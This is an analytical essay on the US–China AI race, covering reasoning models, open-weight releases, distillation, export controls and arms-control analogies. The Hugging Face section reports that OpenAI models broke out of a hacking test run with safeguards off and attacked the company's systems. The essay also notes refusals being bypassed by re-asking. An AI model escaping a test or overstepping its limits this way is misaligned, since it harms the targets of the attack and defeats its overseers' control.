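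R1's training added some worked examples to make its reasoning easier to read. The model scored 79.8 per cent on a hard school mathematics competition, and DeepSeek reported a score of 79.2 for OpenAI's o1. A week after the release, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, because investors feared that good AI might need fewer chips.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that month in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He argued that spending more usually produces better models, and that more efficient methods let companies get better models for the same money. Occasionally, researchers also find something new to scale up. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was a recent example, so every company was still spending little on it. Raising that spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, so several companies could make good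 reasoning models. Amodei expected this period to end quickly as the leaders raised their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

Suppose each tenfold increase in spending on reinforcement learning adds the same amount of capability. A lab that can afford $100 million can easily keep up when the best model in the world costs $1 million to train this way, but once the best model costs $1 billion, the lab is behind by the capability that one tenfold increase adds.

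DeepSeek's own figures fit the first half of the argument. The company later put the cost of R1's extra training at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for V3. These sums leave out earlier experiments, staff and chip purchases. Amodei also had an interest in the conclusion, since he was arguing for tighter controls on chip sales to his company's Chinese competitors.

Epoch AI's scores can be used to check the second half. The table lists some of the strongest Chinese models since late 2024, each with the earliest American model that scored higher. The last column compares each Chinese model with the best American model available when the Chinese one came out.

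| Chinese model | Released | Score | First American model to score higher | Lag in months | Points behind the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | o1-preview, September 2024 | 3.5 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | o3, April 2025 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
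| Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba) | May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 5.2 | 8.2 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 | 5.2 |

R1 cut the gap from 9.6 points to three in less than a month. The gap then reopened, as Amodei had predicted, but it has not kept growing. By July 2026 the lag was shorter than it had been the previous December, although American labs still had far more compute. The scores are only accurate to within a few points, so the ends of Epoch AI's range for Kimi K3 imply a lag of about three to seven months.

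The one-month lag also makes R1 look closer than it was, because labs can have stronger models they haven't released. OpenAI had announced o3, a much stronger model, in December 2024 but did not release it until the following April. Afterwards, Chinese labs kept up partly through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Wang also credits distillation with helping them stay close behind, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. Several Chinese labs also publish their models' weights, which helps other labs that are behind.

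Reasoning models partly reset the leaders' advantage. They made a lead in pretraining less decisive for a few months, but they ran on the same chips and started from a pretrained model, so most of what the leaders had built was still useful. OpenAI, one of the leaders, was also the first to introduce them.

### A follower that gains by being behind

*Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) models two countries that can grow food or make manufactured goods. Manufacturers get better with experience, and what one firm learns soon spreads to others in its country, but not abroad. The country with more experience makes the manufactured goods and pays higher wages. Then someone invents a manufacturing method that will eventually be much better, but at first experienced manufacturers do better with the old one.

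A made-up example shows how the follower gets ahead. Experienced workers in the leading country make ten units an hour by the old method and earn 2 an hour, so each unit costs 0.20. With the new method they would make only six units an hour at first, at 0.33 each, so it makes sense for them to keep the old one. Workers in the following country earn 1 an hour. They have little experience and would make four units an hour by the old method, at 0.25 each, which is too expensive to compete. With the new method they also make six, at about 0.17 each, so they can enter the market. They improve with practice, and once they reach 20 units an hour the leader has lost its lead.

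In this economic model, the leading country keeps the old method because its high wages make it too expensive to be a beginner again, not because it is complacent. This requires a large wage gap and a new method that looks worse to experienced producers at first but ends up much better. Experience with the old method must also be of little help with the new one. Reasoning models don't meet that last condition, because a lab that is good at pretraining has a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

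AI labs face a rough equivalent of high wages, because a chip that OpenAI gives to a strange new design can't serve paying customers or train its next model. A start-up with few customers gives up much less. But the leading labs have enough chips to set aside a few per cent for such experiments, whereas the firms in the economic model are small and compete on price. Rivals would also pick up whatever one of those firms learned, so none has a reason to accept early losses. A frontier lab keeps most of its discoveries to itself for a while, and investors are willing to fund its losses.

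Companies now betting on other designs provide a first, very incomplete test of the theory. Inception, an American start-up, released a language model called Mercury in February 2025 and raised $50 million that November. Most models write one token after another, but Mercury starts with a rough version of the whole text and refines many tokens at once. This technique, called diffusion, makes it much faster. Inception compared Mercury with the leaders' small, fast models rather than their best ones, which fits the part of the theory in which a new method starts out worse. But Google showed its own diffusion model, Gemini Diffusion, three months after Mercury appeared, and it is hard to use a new method to overtake a leader that tries it that early.

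Yann LeCun, who long led AI research at Meta, argues that predicting the next token will never produce human-level intelligence. He left Meta to found AMI Labs, which is developing "world models". These learn from video and other sensory data to predict how a situation will change, without predicting every detail. AMI Labs raised about $1 billion in its first funding round in March 2026. That is unusually large for a first round, but it is less than one per cent of American private investment in AI in 2024, which Segal reports was more than $109 billion.

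Neither company fits the model's follower. Both compete with the frontier labs for the same expensive researchers, and LeCun came from one of the largest American AI companies. China fits better because it has lower costs and less to lose. Wang reports that some Chinese researchers expect robots that use AI models to be a better route to general intelligence than better models alone. Wang is not sure they are right, but if they are, China's manufacturing experience would matter more than it does now.

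### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, offered a different reason why newcomers struggle. She argued that a research idea can beat a better one because it suits the chips and software that happen to exist. Her main example is neural networks, the family that includes transformers. Researchers had most of the key ideas by the end of the 1980s, but the computers of the time did calculations mostly one after another. The networks took off only around 2012, when researchers began training them on GPUs, chips designed for video games. Hooker cites a task that took 16,000 ordinary processor cores, and a year later took only two cores and four GPUs.

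The transformer was the next design to benefit from suiting the available chips, because it was designed to run in parallel. Chip companies have since built their products around it, so each new generation of chips makes it harder for a different design to compete. This protects the leading labs whether or not they try to discourage rivals. Researchers whose ideas need unusual chips will also find it hard to show that those ideas work if they can't get the chips.

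Chinese labs have tried to change attention, the most computationally demanding part of the transformer, while staying on ordinary chips. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot's Kimi Linear, both from the autumn of 2025, use a kind of attention in about three-quarters of their layers that needs less computation, especially as the text gets longer. A shortage of chips gives their makers a strong reason to experiment. But the Chinese company MiniMax, which had used a similar technique in one model, went back to full attention in the next. Its engineers explained that the more efficient methods still had weaknesses that were hard to detect and less mature software. This is close to what Hooker's theory predicts, but it would also happen if full attention were simply better.

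A few newcomers want to change the hardware too. Unconventional AI, an American company founded by the chip designer Naveen Rao, raised $475 million in December 2025 to build computers that run neural networks with much less energy. Its plan is harder than Inception's because it needs both new chips and models that suit them. Hooker has also left the large labs and co-founded Adaption Labs in 2025 because she thinks making models ever larger has become inefficient.

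If export controls eventually force Chinese labs to use Chinese chips, the labs may find model designs that work better on those chips than on Nvidia's. Wang expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to competing with the best American ones, so these designs would have to make up for much slower hardware.

None of these efforts has yet overtaken the frontier labs. That is weak evidence against leapfrogging, because under the theory a new method should look worse for a while. OpenAI and Anthropic also don't publish their designs, so outsiders cannot tell how far they have moved from the original transformer.

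### When the leader's own AI does the research

A leader may be able to avoid being leapfrogged if its own AI finds the next method first, since it would then have both the discovery and the most chips to use it on. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, like the one it had already brought in mathematics.

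Pachocki also published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from the company's own files that the models had not trained on. He wanted labs to use such figures to set the kind of shared limits on AI progress that Amodei had proposed, and he accepted that competitors would learn more about OpenAI's position. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. By Raschka's formula, these three models typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37, 40 and 47 per cent.

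Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast, according to METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The exact ratio depends on how one draws the trend lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times.

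The record shows that OpenAI is getting better at pretraining, but not that AI is responsible. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous commenter suggests a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and when it solved the problem, two years of human research produced its gains all at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits this account. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens during the period and used a small amount of test data, so part of the curve's shape may come from the measurement.

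The loss curve measures only half of the current method. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss record in December. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less sharply, and that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's shows a matching jump in capability. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning, and that this can raise test scores without changing the loss.

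Even a jump in capability would not prove that AI had found something new. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running comment thread, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) argues that progress on the index roughly doubled in speed at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. Anthropic's speed-up might be the same gain from reasoning models that OpenAI had earlier, though many people credit coding agents. If so, Anthropic took about a year longer than OpenAI to benefit fully from a method whose first results DeepSeek matched within months.

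Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested more directly whether AI is good at choosing experiments. In *TasteVal*, they gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research, including choosing data for pretraining and training small language models. Each participant proposed experiments, and the same AI coding agent ran them all on one Nvidia H100 chip, for at most 40 hours of computing. The experts could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret the results. Jaffe and Sherburn then asked how much computing a model needed to match the best expert's score on each problem.

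Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, using compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. Models' efficiency has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025 as they have learned to waste fewer experiments. The quality of their final results has improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months with no sign of speeding up.

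If the faster trend continued and a leader kept its best models to itself, a six-month lead would give it AI researchers four times as efficient as the follower's. That and Wang's sevenfold lead in compute would together suggest a 28-fold advantage in useful experiments. The true figure would probably be smaller, because TasteVal measures how long one chip takes, and running experiments in parallel doesn't replace learning from one before starting the next. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superhuman AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

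Followers may get some of the same help. Claude Opus 5.5 has been released, so a start-up can pay to use it for research on a design that would hurt Anthropic, unless Anthropic restricts such work. Frontier labs have better unreleased models, but their lead in research tools lasts only as long as those models stay private and better than the ones their rivals can use.

Research at the labs is also messier than benchmark tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared figures from inside OpenAI and Google with forecasts of how long a task AI can complete. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the forecast lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. AI that handles shorter tasks can still speed up research, but people have to join those tasks together.

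TasteVal also supplies the problems, and they have quick, clear scores. Jaffe and Sherburn count choosing problems as part of research taste, but they did not test it. A lab trying to replace the transformer would need that ability most, because the right idea might score worse than the lab's current design for months or years.

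## Open-weight AI models

A follower can cut into a frontier lab's lead by using the usual methods to build a model that is almost as good, then giving it away. The leaders are again OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make money by selling access to models that stay on computers they control. The main followers are four Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai) and, until 2026, Meta. Free models make the leaders' models worth less, but the leaders keep their chips and staff, so this is at most a partial reset.

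### What a developer gives away

Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, and the files take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). They would fit on a portable drive, but running the model at a useful speed takes a rack of expensive chips. Anyone who has the files can run K3 privately, train it further on their own data, or build a product on it.

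Kimi K3's weights don't include the training data, or the compute and experience that Moonshot would use to make its next model, so a rival can adapt K3 but could not rebuild it from scratch. Lv (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that Moonshot also published a technical report and three pieces of its training software.

Developers can attach conditions too, and Moonshot tightened its terms as its models improved. The licence for Kimi K2, released in July 2025, only required very large commercial users to display the model's name. Under the K3 licence, a company that sells access to AI models and takes in more than $20 million over a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

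A developer cannot take back an open-weight model after releasing it, though it can change the terms of its next release. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, explains why. The owner of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model. Once a model's weights are released, people can copy the files and run them where nobody is watching, and they can often train away its refusals of harmful requests. In AISI's tests, the refusals hardly mattered anyway. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes declined a hacking task, but the testers got past this by asking again.

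### Why followers give models away

Suppose a leader earns 100 a year from its best model and a follower earns 10 from a slightly weaker one. The follower publishes its model's weights, other companies start selling access to the same model, and the follower's sales fall to 4. Customers who don't need the best model leave the leader or bargain for a discount, and the leader's income falls to 60. The follower has given up 6 and cost its rival 40. If the leader published its own best model, it would give up most of its 100. These invented numbers illustrate the replacement effect, since a company with few sales has little to lose by making its product free.

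Reducing a leader's income does little for a follower unless the leader would have spent that money on its next model, or the follower sells something that becomes more valuable when models are cheap. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who runs AI, so it gains when more companies run their own models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that released its first open model in October 2026. Alibaba also sells something that becomes more valuable when models are cheap, since it rents out computing power.

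Moonshot had a more pressing reason to release K3's weights. According to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, it stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Customers it couldn't serve could get K3 from other providers.

Openness also helps a company that foreign customers don't trust. A business that would never send its data to a server in China may be willing to run a Chinese model on its own machines. Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, said in November 2025 that the company had to be open "right now" if people were going to use its models (quoted in Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). His wording leaves open the possibility that Z.ai will change this policy later.

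The strategy has won users. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, all came from China. OpenRouter's ranking overstates Chinese models' share of the whole market, because large customers often buy directly from American labs.

Price is part of the appeal of open-weight models. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on hacking tasks that both solved every time. In one pair, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. But publishing weights does not always lead companies to compete on price. Willison found seven companies offering Moonshot's K3 through OpenRouter on the day of its release, most of them at Moonshot's own price. K3 is expensive for anyone to run, and its licence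 gives Moonshot some control over the larger hosts.

Developers of open-weight models still need money for training. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects the Chinese open-weight labs to have trouble raising it before others do, possibly by the end of 2026.

### Did developers close their models as they caught up?

If followers publish their models because they have little to lose, they should publish less once those models are good enough to sell. Meta is the best-known case. In a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that giving away its Llama models cost Meta little because selling access to models was not its business, and that he did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed system. He also expected outside developers to improve Llama, and argued that openness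 would keep power from concentrating in a few companies.

A year later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without publishing its weights. The table uses rough scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026 to show how far each model was behind the best one on sale when it came out.

| Developer | Model | Released | Weights | Points behind the best |
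|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | Published | 13 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | Kept | 3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | Published | 2 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Kept | 5 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Plus | April 2026 | Kept | 9 |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Published | 7 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | February 2026 | Published | 9 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Published | 6 |

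Meta behaved as the theory predicts, giving models away when it was far behind and stopping when it had nearly caught up. Zuckerberg had said in an April 2024 interview that Meta might stop publishing models if they became dangerous enough, so he could claim that stopping was consistent with what he had said.

Alibaba doesn't fit the pattern of companies closing their models as they catch up. It published a model that was about two points behind the leader, then kept private two later ones that were further behind. It also kept publishing smaller models, and it may want to sell its largest ones through its own cloud, which would still be a commercial reason for closing them.

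DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still publish the weights of their main models, though Moonshot's new licence is a step towards keeping more of the income. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that closed models give only a temporary advantage and that publishing helps to attract good researchers. DeepSeek has kept publishing through V4-Pro, but it has never had to decide whether to publish the best model in the world.

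OpenAI is an example of a leader that publishes some models but keeps its best one closed. Between 2019 and 2025 it released no open language model. After DeepSeek-R1 appeared, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had been on the wrong side of history about openness. On 5 August 2025 it published gpt-oss in two sizes. Two days later it began selling GPT-5, which scores nine points higher than the larger gpt-oss model. Customers still had to pay for OpenAI's best model, but those considering a free Chinese model now had an American alternative. Google similarly publishes its small Gemma models and keeps Gemini closed.

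### How far behind open models are in 2026

How much an open model hurts the leaders depends largely on how far it trails their best models. Epoch AI estimated that from January to late May 2026, the best open model trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points on its index. This estimate counts an open model as level with a closed one if the closed one was not significantly better. Requiring the open model to score strictly higher widens the gap to six months. Epoch's figure for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months, so the gap seems not to have closed.

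Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap between open and closed models may be larger. Labs sometimes hold back their best models, and open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, puts the gap on private tests at almost twice the gap on public ones. Some of that difference may come from testers using open models through hosting companies, which sometimes run them badly.

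In hacking tests, AISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four months older on short tasks and up to seven months older on simulated attacks against a whole network. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a gap of six to seven months in October, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. The two organisations use different tests, so their figures do not show whether the gap grew between July and October.

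K3 looked like a bigger jump. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Alibaba owns Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, as the article discloses. Some rankings supported the claim, and one placed K3 third in the world. But Moonshot said that K3 still trailed the most powerful closed models, and British and American government testers found it well behind other leading models at hacking. At least in hacking, the American lead was probably longer than weeks.

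### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face, the American company that runs the main website for sharing AI models, relied on a Chinese open model in an emergency. It had detected an intruder in its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a weekend attack in which a swarm of AI agents stole passwords and moved between groups of computers. The attackers left a log of more than 17,000 events.

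Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyze the log of the attack with leading commercial models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers and rebuilt the sequence of events in hours instead of days, without sending any stolen credentials outside the company. They did not name the commercial models.

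The attackers turned out to be OpenAI's own models, which had broken out of a hacking test that OpenAI was running with the safeguards switched off.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, used the episode to argue that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones would do anyway (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson, telling defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. It also said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". This restraint is more convincing because the company's business depends on people sharing open models.

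The filters did fail here, but a lab can address that without publishing weights by verifying customers' identities and relaxing the filters for security teams. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its programme for doing this, but a defender needs approval before the attack. The defenders could use GLM-5.2 without approval, so an attacker could have used it equally well.

### Training on a rival's outputs

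Even when a developer keeps its model's weights private, a competitor can buy access and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. American labs have accused Chinese labs of doing this. The leading developer earns a little from each answer it sells but loses some of its lead.

*Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, Associated Press, 2026) reports an April memo on distillation by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. In July, a week after K3 was released, Kratsios accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable model. He accepted that companies legitimately use distillation to make small, cheap models, but objected to doing it secretly and on a large scale. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the White House distinguishes authorised copying from copying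 through fake accounts or in breach of a company's terms.

Not everyone at the American labs agreed that copying explained K3. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from OpenAI's. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not think distillation could explain K3's performance, and Lambert thinks people overrate its effect in general. Ball has warned that a world full of open models could end in "full AI communism", so his doubt carries some weight.

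Anthropic has complained most, and critics reply that it is in a weak position to object because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. That is a fair point about consistency, but it doesn't show whether the copying Anthropic complains about happened or how much it helped.

Zhou summarises the new defences against copying that Anthropic described in October. Anthropic stopped users from editing the record of a conversation to draw out the model's reasoning, built a system to detect bulk copying, and began charging for some malicious requests that return nothing useful. It said these steps reduced the amount of reasoning copiers could extract by 90 to 99 per cent, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. It also admitted that the defences cost it revenue and would inconvenience some honest customers.

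If copying is what keeps Chinese labs close, and the other American labs adopt similar defences, Chinese labs should start to fall behind in 2027. If the gap instead stays at about four months, Ball and Lambert were probably right.

### American policy from 2025 to late 2026

The United States government is in an odd position because the best American models are closed and the best open ones are Chinese. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration left developers free to decide whether to publish weights but promised to support open models, hoping that American ones would become the standard in business and research around the world.

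Meanwhile, other officials were trying to keep Chinese models out of the United States. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports four attempts in 2025. The Commerce Department considered putting Chinese labs on the Entity List, which would stop American companies from doing business with them without a licence, and drafted supply-chain rules against their models. Security agencies considered a public warning, and the White House considered an order making American hosts of Chinese models liable for security breaches. Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped all four.

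The first hard restriction applied to an American company, Anthropic. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered it to get a licence before giving any foreigner, including its own foreign employees, access to its Fable and Mythos models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export controls. The government had received reports that users could get around Fable's safeguards against hacking, though Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. Anthropic switched both models off. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the department withdrew the order on 30 June.

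The order could work only because Anthropic had kept the weights. A letter from the Commerce Department could not have recalled GLM-5.2, because its weights were public. A Chinese developer stressed this difference, telling the South China Morning Post that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment".

K3 revived the idea of banning open models. Sacks accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to remove their open competition, and an anonymous source told Axios that the labs or their allies had proposed such a ban every three to five months. On 24 July Microsoft, Nvidia and others published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), which more than 270 companies had signed by early August. Meta and Google signed it, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed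 later. Anthropic was the only frontier lab to refuse, according to *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026).

In early August the White House settled on a voluntary scheme for testing powerful models before release. The scheme would exempt open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). It covers closed models that companies choose to submit, as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explains, and a Chinese lab has no reason to cooperate with it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the exemption could help Chinese developers.

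In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table", and Uren thought it certain that some Chinese companies would end up on the list. By mid-October none had. Congress was considering narrower measures. One bill would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would also bar the Defense Department from using models derived from Chinese ones, so renaming or lightly retraining a Chinese model would not get around the ban. Neither measure had become law.

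Washington has interfered more with Anthropic, its own leading company, than with the followers. It had more power over Anthropic, and many American businesses now save money by using Chinese models. The same difference in interests between a country and its largest suppliers let NASA fund ULA's competitor, but here the newcomers are mostly foreign.

### Safety and self-interest

Dario Amodei set out the safety case in a post that Anthropic published three days after the letter. He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good and said Anthropic had never asked for a ban. He worried that nobody can monitor or withdraw an open model that could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. He argued that attackers may have a large advantage in biology, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years.

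Some evidence already supports the concern about hacking. Epoch AI researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. For six releases, the model turned the fixes into attacks that worked with a single click, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

The companies behind the July letter conceded that nobody can reverse a release, but argued that closed models can also fail or be stolen in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them creates a few points of failure. Outside researchers can examine an open model for flaws, and AISI says some of its safety research needs access to weights. The signatories and Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, also argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Papadatos of the research group SaferAI answered in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On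 safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

The reply about concentration is the stronger one, and it would hold even if the closed labs behaved better. The claim that openness favours defenders is plausible for software, where a company can fix a known flaw in days, but much less so for viruses. Open models are also months behind the best closed ones, which gives defenders with access to those closed models some time to prepare.

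A leader's motives are harder to judge than its arguments, because the abilities that make a model dangerous to publish are mostly the ones customers will pay for. Concern for safety or for money alone would therefore lead a lab to keep its best model closed. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official quoted by The Decoder, thinks the dispute is mostly about money and market power. Britain's case against submarines was similarly mixed, since the drowning of crews was a real horror and a ban would also have benefited Britain, which had the largest navy.

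Safety and commercial motives are easier to tell apart in cases where they would lead to different choices. In February 2019, when OpenAI had no product to sell, it withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model, citing misuse. It published the model nine months later after finding no strong evidence of harm. Revenue explains that decision poorly, although critics suspected a bid for publicity. Amodei opposed stopping American businesses from using Chinese models, even though he pointed out that a ban would have shielded American AI companies from competition. He also wants mandatory tests that would apply to Anthropic's own models. But he supports tighter chip controls and action against distillation, both of which would help Anthropic commercially. Anthropic has also not released the weights of its oldest Claude models, which are much weaker than open models anyone can download today. Safety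 can hardly explain that, though a wish to protect trade secrets might.

Companies that publicly support open models also gave up little by doing so. Nvidia profits from open models. Google and OpenAI signed a letter praising openness while keeping their best models closed, and Meta signed it three months after withholding the weights of Muse Spark.

China's government may soon face the choice as well. Uren cites reports that Beijing is considering export limits on new open-weight models, and expects the government to become uncomfortable with companies releasing powerful hacking tools to the public. If it imposes limits, outsiders will have the same trouble judging its motives, because by then Chinese labs may have models that foreigners would pay for.

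## International agreements to slow or limit AI

The United States, with its frontier labs, leads China in AI. The two countries could agree to pause the development of stronger models, slow it down, or set a capability limit that no model may exceed. Even if both fully complied, each option would affect the American lead differently. The heads of several American labs asked for limits in 2026, and critics accuse them of wanting rules that protect their own lead.

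### How the form of a limit changes who gains

If the United States is nine months ahead, the top of Dan Wang's range, and both countries are progressing at the same pace, a six-month pause by the United States alone would cut its lead to three months. A six-month pause by both countries would keep the lead at nine months. An agreement to cap AI capabilities at the level of the best current American model would stop American labs at once but let Chinese labs continue, and they would catch up in nine months.

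A leader should prefer a common pause or slowdown, while a follower should prefer a ceiling that the leader has already reached. If both sides halved their speed, China would need 18 months instead of nine to reach today's American level.

These results change if the leader's own AI speeds up its research. In the last column of the table, American labs gain two points a month and Chinese labs still gain one.

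| Limit lasting six months | Lead afterwards, equal speeds | Lead afterwards, faster American research |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 15 |
| Only the United States pauses | 3 | 3 |
| Both pause | 9 | 9 |
| Ceiling of 9 points | 3 | 3 |

With faster American research, a pause by both countries leaves China nine points behind instead of 15. The deal would be better for China than no deal, even though it seems to keep China in second place. But the United States would give up more by signing it, and would lose 12 points instead of six by pausing alone.

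Cheating can make a joint pause one-sided. If China signed and then secretly continued at full speed, the American lead would fall to three months, just as if the United States had paused alone. If American labs cheated, their lead would grow to 15 months, or to 21 with the faster research. The damage depends on how long the cheating goes undetected, and each undetected month gives the cheater a larger gain when research is faster.

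A pause on AI models would also not restrict chips unless the agreement covered them. China could use a long pause to improve its chip industry, and the United States could use it to build more data centres, so the two countries' ranking in AI might change as soon as the pause ended.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Two rivals that both build fewer weapons should be just as safe and save money, yet they seldom manage to do this. Governments can reduce the risk of cheating by letting inspectors in, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) finds that the inspections themselves are the main obstacle.

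In one model of arms control, one state can arm in secret and the other can watch it, attack it or arm in response. An agreement has to meet two conditions. First, the chance of catching a cheat must be high enough to deter cheating. Second, because inspectors who search a base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it, they must not learn so much that their own government would rather attack, or start arming, than keep the agreement.

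An invented example shows how the two conditions can conflict. Suppose China gains 40 if it cheats undetected, and loses 20 if the United States detects the cheating and ends the agreement. Once the chance of detection passes two-thirds, China loses on average by cheating. American satellites and spies alone give a 40 per cent chance, and inspections can raise it. But each percentage point that inspections add also gives the United States secrets worth 1, and the agreement is worth only 20 to it. Above 60 per cent, the United States does better by breaking the agreement and using what it has learned, so no level of inspection works. If each point revealed half as much, the upper limit would be 80 per cent, and any chance of detection between 67 and 80 per cent would give both countries reason to comply.

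Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, some agreement would always be possible, no matter how tempting cheating was.

Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use them to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured Washington, which invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed weaknesses in its forces. The great powers could still limit battleships, because spies could count them without inspections. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

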